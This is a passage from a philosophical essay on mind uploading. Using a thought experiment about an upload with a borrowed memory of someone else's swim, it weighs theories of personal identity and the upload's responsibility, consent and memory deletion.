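In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) defends a strong version of this answer. He distinguishes between the self that experiences each moment and the self made up of a person's accumulated memories and skills, and argues that "you" should mean the second. He also describes an operation for deep aneurysms in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to about 10°C and stop the heart for up to an hour. The neurons stop signalling, yet patients wake up and return to their lives, so a person can survive a complete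 halt in brain activity. But the patient wakes with the same brain she had before, so the operation cannot show that a copy would also preserve the person.

Psychological continuity alone cannot determine which of two uploads from one scan is Ada. According to the theory of branching identity, she continues in both. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) defends this theory using a case in which the original brain survives the scan. Wiley argues that it is circular to say, as many people do, that the upload must be a mere copy because you would go on looking out of your own eyes. This assumes that "you" are the person in the old body, which is the point in dispute. The upload will report just as sincerely that it has woken up somewhere new, and people who fall asleep in a car and wake up in another town do not suspect that a copy has replaced them. Wiley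 compares the split to cell division, in which both cells descend equally from the first and neither is the original.

If Wiley is right, each of Ada's two uploads can truly say "I fell out of the apple tree", but neither can claim what the other did after they separated. This requires a strange account of what a person is, because Wiley treats identity as a type, a pattern that several bodies can share. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which can have many instances just as a book can have many copies. But he points out that the leading theories of personal identity take a mind to be a concrete, particular thing. An abstract pattern also cannot fall out of a tree by itself, so a supporter of branching would have to say that the pattern fell because a body that carried it did.

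Hauskeller thinks the upload would very likely be a different self. He imagines two people reading *Ulysses* at the same pace, both so absorbed that they think of nothing else. Their minds have the same contents, but they are still two people. He thinks that a scan can copy only information, and that a self is no more a piece of information than a reader is part of a book. Arnold Zuboff has argued that the self is the same quality in every mind, in which case two identical minds could not have different selves. Hauskeller answers that Ada would then have no need to upload, because she would already live on in everybody else.

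This is a good reply to Zuboff, but the comparison with readers starts with two people who already have separate lives. Ada's case is closer to one reader stopping in the middle of a page and another beginning at the next word, which the comparison does not address. Wang reaches a conclusion like Hauskeller's from the claim that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system. There is no point in continuing as an upload that is not conscious, and if the upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to it and not to the person whose brain was scanned.

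Opinion is divided, even among people with a stake in the matter. Of the 22 practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, 16 at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival, and five at least leaned against it. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers, published in 2023, in which 40.1% thought a person who uses a teletransporter dies and 35.2% thought she survives. In the 2009 survey, slightly more philosophers had chosen survival than death.

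The upload would remember the same branch giving way whichever of these theories it accepted. Depending on the theory, it would say "I fell", "I fell, and so did any other upload from my scan", or "Ada fell". Its own conviction would not help it choose between them. One of the practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was running on. Either reaction would be evidence of what Ada had believed, but not of whether she had survived.

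### Whether a self needs a past it lived

If the upload is a new person, it has lived through nothing when it first wakes up, although it seems to remember decades of life. One might think it therefore lacks a proper self. Schechtman has long connected selfhood with the stories people tell about their lives. The interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* discusses her comparison of personal identity to a piece of music, which exists only as it unfolds over time. By that comparison, the new person would start halfway through someone else's piece.

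Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, denies that a self needs a history of lived experience. He locates identity in a person's present memory of herself as a person, and does not require an unbroken stream of experience. On this view, the upload would be a person from its first second. The case of Tulving's patient K.C. gives this some support, since he was plainly still a person after his accident, although, unlike the upload, he had lived the life he could no longer recall. A newborn baby has lived through almost nothing, and we still consider her a person.

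However, present memory seems better suited to making the upload someone than to determining who it is. If technicians gave it a false memory of thirty years as a lighthouse keeper, it would remember being a keeper even though it had never kept a lighthouse.

Schechtman herself came to think that a coherent story was not enough. In *Empathic access* (2001), she argued that narrative theories and theories of psychological continuity both leave out a relationship she called empathic access. Peter Goldie, in *Empathy with One's Past* (2011), describes it as remembering one's past from the inside, with a fundamental sympathy for the states one remembers. A woman of fifty has it if she remembers how badly she wanted to leave home at seventeen and can still feel that desire.

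The upload would probably have empathic access to Ada in the apple tree. It recalls wanting to climb higher, and it would want the same again. If Ben's dread of deep water was transferred with the trace, the upload would recall it from the inside but find it baffling. But it could also sympathize with Ben and not with Ada. If Ada spent a year at school tormenting a younger girl, the upload might remember that with disgust, yet warm at once to Ben's pleasure in the cold.

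Goldie convincingly rejects the idea that a person survives only if she keeps empathic access to her past, partly because it would rule out profound personal progress through radical change. A former bully who has lost all sympathy with her old cruelty has good reason to say "I did that", but it would be false if losing that sympathy had made her a different person. Empathic access is therefore a better guide to how much a remembered life still means to the upload than to whether the upload lived it.

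### Four attitudes to Ben's swim

It would be simplest for the upload to claim Ben's swim as its own, saying "I swam" and counting the lake among the places it had been, but the claim would be false. It would also lead to other mistakes. The upload might believe that it could swim, or find that it had apparently been in the lake and at Ada's dentist on the same morning. The upload would still have some reason to make the claim, because the recollection happens in the upload, from the swimmer's point of view, and may by now affect what it enjoys and fears.

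Claiming Ben's memories as one's own would become more reasonable as they replaced more of Ada's. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) describes a spectrum of cases that Parfit developed from a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. A person at one end has only her own memories, a person at the other end has only someone else's, and those in between have a mixture. Parfit concluded that who the people in the middle are may be an empty question. An upload of Ada with one borrowed memory of a swim is so close to Ada's end of the spectrum that Parfit's conclusion does not justify claiming the swim as its own.

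The upload might instead treat the memory of the swim as an inheritance, like a watch left to a man by his grandfather. The man owns the watch but would be lying if he said he had bought it, and the upload would be lying if it said it had done Ben's swim. The memory will probably go on feeling like part of the upload's own life, so the upload will have to keep correcting itself. The comparison may also make what the technicians did seem more acceptable than it was, because a grandfather usually means to leave his watch to someone, whereas Ben may never have meant to pass on his memory.

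A more cautious upload would treat the recollection as testimony. It would ask where the trace came from, whether Ben was likely to have misremembered, and which details its own imagination had supplied. This caution fits the evidence, since even Jane needed to know roughly where her memories came from before she could conclude anything about Venice. But a witness chooses what to say and can answer questions, whereas Ben never told the upload anything, and the upload has partly imagined the scene it is trying to check. If it kept only the facts, it would also lose some idea of what the swim was like for Ben, which it could not have got from his diary.

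Finally, the upload could disown the memory of the swim and refuse to rely on it or talk about it. It would then be in little danger of mistaking Ben's past for its own. But it can disown a belief more easily than a fear. If the trace has made it uneasy about deep water, it will still be uneasy, and will have rejected the memory that explains why. It also could not safely disown every memory of events it did not live through. If the upload is a new person, that would include Ada's whole life, and it would start with no memories it could rely on.

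Memories of a life the upload did not live are best described as inherited. The upload can still check their details as carefully as it would check a witness's account.

### Guilt, pride and promises

Suppose Ben ignored Gwen's first shout. She hurried along the wet jetty, slipped and broke her wrist before he turned back. The upload remembers deciding not to listen. It may well feel guilty, but guilt is a response to what one has done oneself, and the upload did not ignore Gwen. It can be sorry that she was hurt, and it can learn to listen when people shout.

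Pride works the same way. If Ben had pulled a child out of the water, the upload could admire him for it but would not deserve credit. It would need to watch for the self-flattering bias that appeared in the twins' disputed memories. It cannot consistently claim the rescue as its own while disowning the broken wrist.

Whether the upload is responsible for Ada's acts depends on the theory of identity. Suppose she embezzled money from a charity and nobody caught her. The upload is guilty if it is Ada, but innocent if it is a new person, even though it remembers forging the receipts. Mark Walker argues in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* (2020) that criminal punishment gives us good moral reasons to let identity branch. If we did not, a thief could escape punishment by having herself duplicated, because neither of the resulting people would be the one who had stolen.

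Walker also considers and rejects David Lewis's account of how there could be two survivors, which holds that two people had shared the thief's body all along. Like Wiley, he distinguishes a type from its instances. Walker's argument gives us a strong reason to want somebody to be answerable for the theft, but it is weaker evidence that Ada survived. A court could order the upload to return the stolen money without deciding who it was, since anyone who ends up with stolen money can owe it back. Sending the upload to prison without deciding who it was would be much harder to justify.

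Promises raise a similar difficulty. Suppose that, before he went in, Ben promised to give Gwen back her mother's letters, which he said were in a tin in the boathouse. The upload remembers making the promise. Remembering it cannot be enough to bind the upload, because technicians could then put twenty minds under the same obligation by copying the trace twenty times. But the upload knows where the letters are, so it has the same reason to tell Gwen as anyone who had read about the tin in Ben's diary.

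If Ada promised to repay her cousin £500, the upload owes the money if it is Ada. On the branching view, two uploads would both have made the promise, although the cousin lent only £500 and should get only £500 back. If the upload is a new person, it promised nothing, but it could hardly keep Ada's savings and ignore her debts. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) emphasises the social construction of identity, which may matter more than the metaphysics when it comes to debts. If the cousin, the bank and the upload all treat the upload as Ada, the cousin will get the money back, but their agreement could not make it true that the upload had once climbed a tree.

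### Gwen's friendship and Ben's consent

Ben's trace might also make the upload fond of Gwen. The fondness would be real, since the upload feels it, but they would not be friends yet, because she has never met the upload. If it claimed Ben's past as its own, it might greet her like an old friend and be hurt when she backed away. If it regarded the memory as inherited, it could introduce itself as someone who knows of her through Ben, as an old friend's daughter might. Even then, it would know how she looked when frightened, which she never chose to show it. Disowning the memory would spare her that, though she might have liked to hear about Ben. If she and the upload became friends, the friendship would be the upload's own, even though its fondness for her began with Ben's trace.

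Ben has a stake in what the upload remembers. He could leave the quarrel with his brother out of his diary, but if he donates a memory trace, he may not know everything it contains. If technicians copy the trace after his death, he cannot object. Even if he agrees to share the memory of a swim, he has not clearly agreed to share what he was thinking at the time. Once the upload has learned his secrets, it can still decline to repeat them. This would be harder if it claimed the memory as its own, because people feel free to tell stories about themselves.

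Some legal scholars and ethicists have proposed new rights to protect the mind, which mostly concern people whose memories are altered. In *Disembodied neurorights*, Guevara and Muñoz discuss proposed rights to mental integrity and personal identity, and quote a warning that adding or removing memories may affect how people recognize themselves. These rights would protect the upload more than Ben, because copying his memories doesn't change his own mind.

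Guevara and Muñoz also think that medical treatment can justify more risk than an intervention without a medical purpose can. By that standard, there would be a better case for giving a borrowed memory of a swim to an upload suffering from isolation than to one that was merely bored. In either case, technicians who installed the memory before starting the upload could not have asked the upload first. If the upload is Ada, she could have agreed while she was alive, but if it is a new person, there was nobody to ask.

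### Deleting the swim

An upload troubled by the memory of the swim might ask the technicians to remove it. In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) propose that people may decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, as long as they do not harm others, or themselves in certain ways, and have no duty to keep the memory. They discuss concerns including truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions and self-knowledge.

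These concerns give the upload little reason to keep Ben's swim. It would lose only one morning, and people often forget mornings. Deleting the memory would also remove a temptation for the upload to believe something false about itself. But if Ben had seen a crime on the far shore and the upload were the only remaining witness, it might have a duty to remember. An upload that is Ada would also have a reason to keep the memory of her embezzlement, because it needs that memory to feel remorse.

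Removing even the memory of the swim could leave the upload with a feeling it can't explain. If the memory had already made the upload nervous of deep water, the nervousness might remain, so the technicians should leave a note of what they removed. They should also ask the upload before removing anything, because a rule that lets people choose for themselves leaves that decision to the upload.

The harm of deleting the memory would probably grow with time. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, warns that modifying memories without considering the social side of a person's life may leave her unable to build and maintain her identity autonomously. If the upload had spent ten years talking to Gwen about that morning, the swim would have become part of a life that the upload really had lived. After the deletion, it would still remember the conversations but would no longer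 know what they had been about.

Deleting Ada's memories of her childhood would be much more serious than deleting her memory of the swim, but it might not kill her. Wiley and Koene distinguish identity, which they think may come in degrees, from survival, which is all or nothing. Reid's old general may share almost nothing with the flogged boy he once was, yet we don't say that the boy died. If Ada survived uploading, she could likewise survive the loss of her childhood memories.

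How the technicians remove the memory also matters. They could edit Ben's trace out of the upload's network, or they could shut the upload down and restart it from a copy saved a week earlier, before they installed the trace. Both methods would remove the swim, but restoring the copy would also erase the upload's other memories of that week. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of emulation regard every branch as a distinct person from the moment it splits off, so that ending one is a death. Others, including Hayworth, think that deleting a branch may be permissible as long as its memories persist. To satisfy them, the technicians could save the week's other memories and add them to the restored copy. But if each branch is a distinct person, the copy would then remember a week that somebody else had lived.
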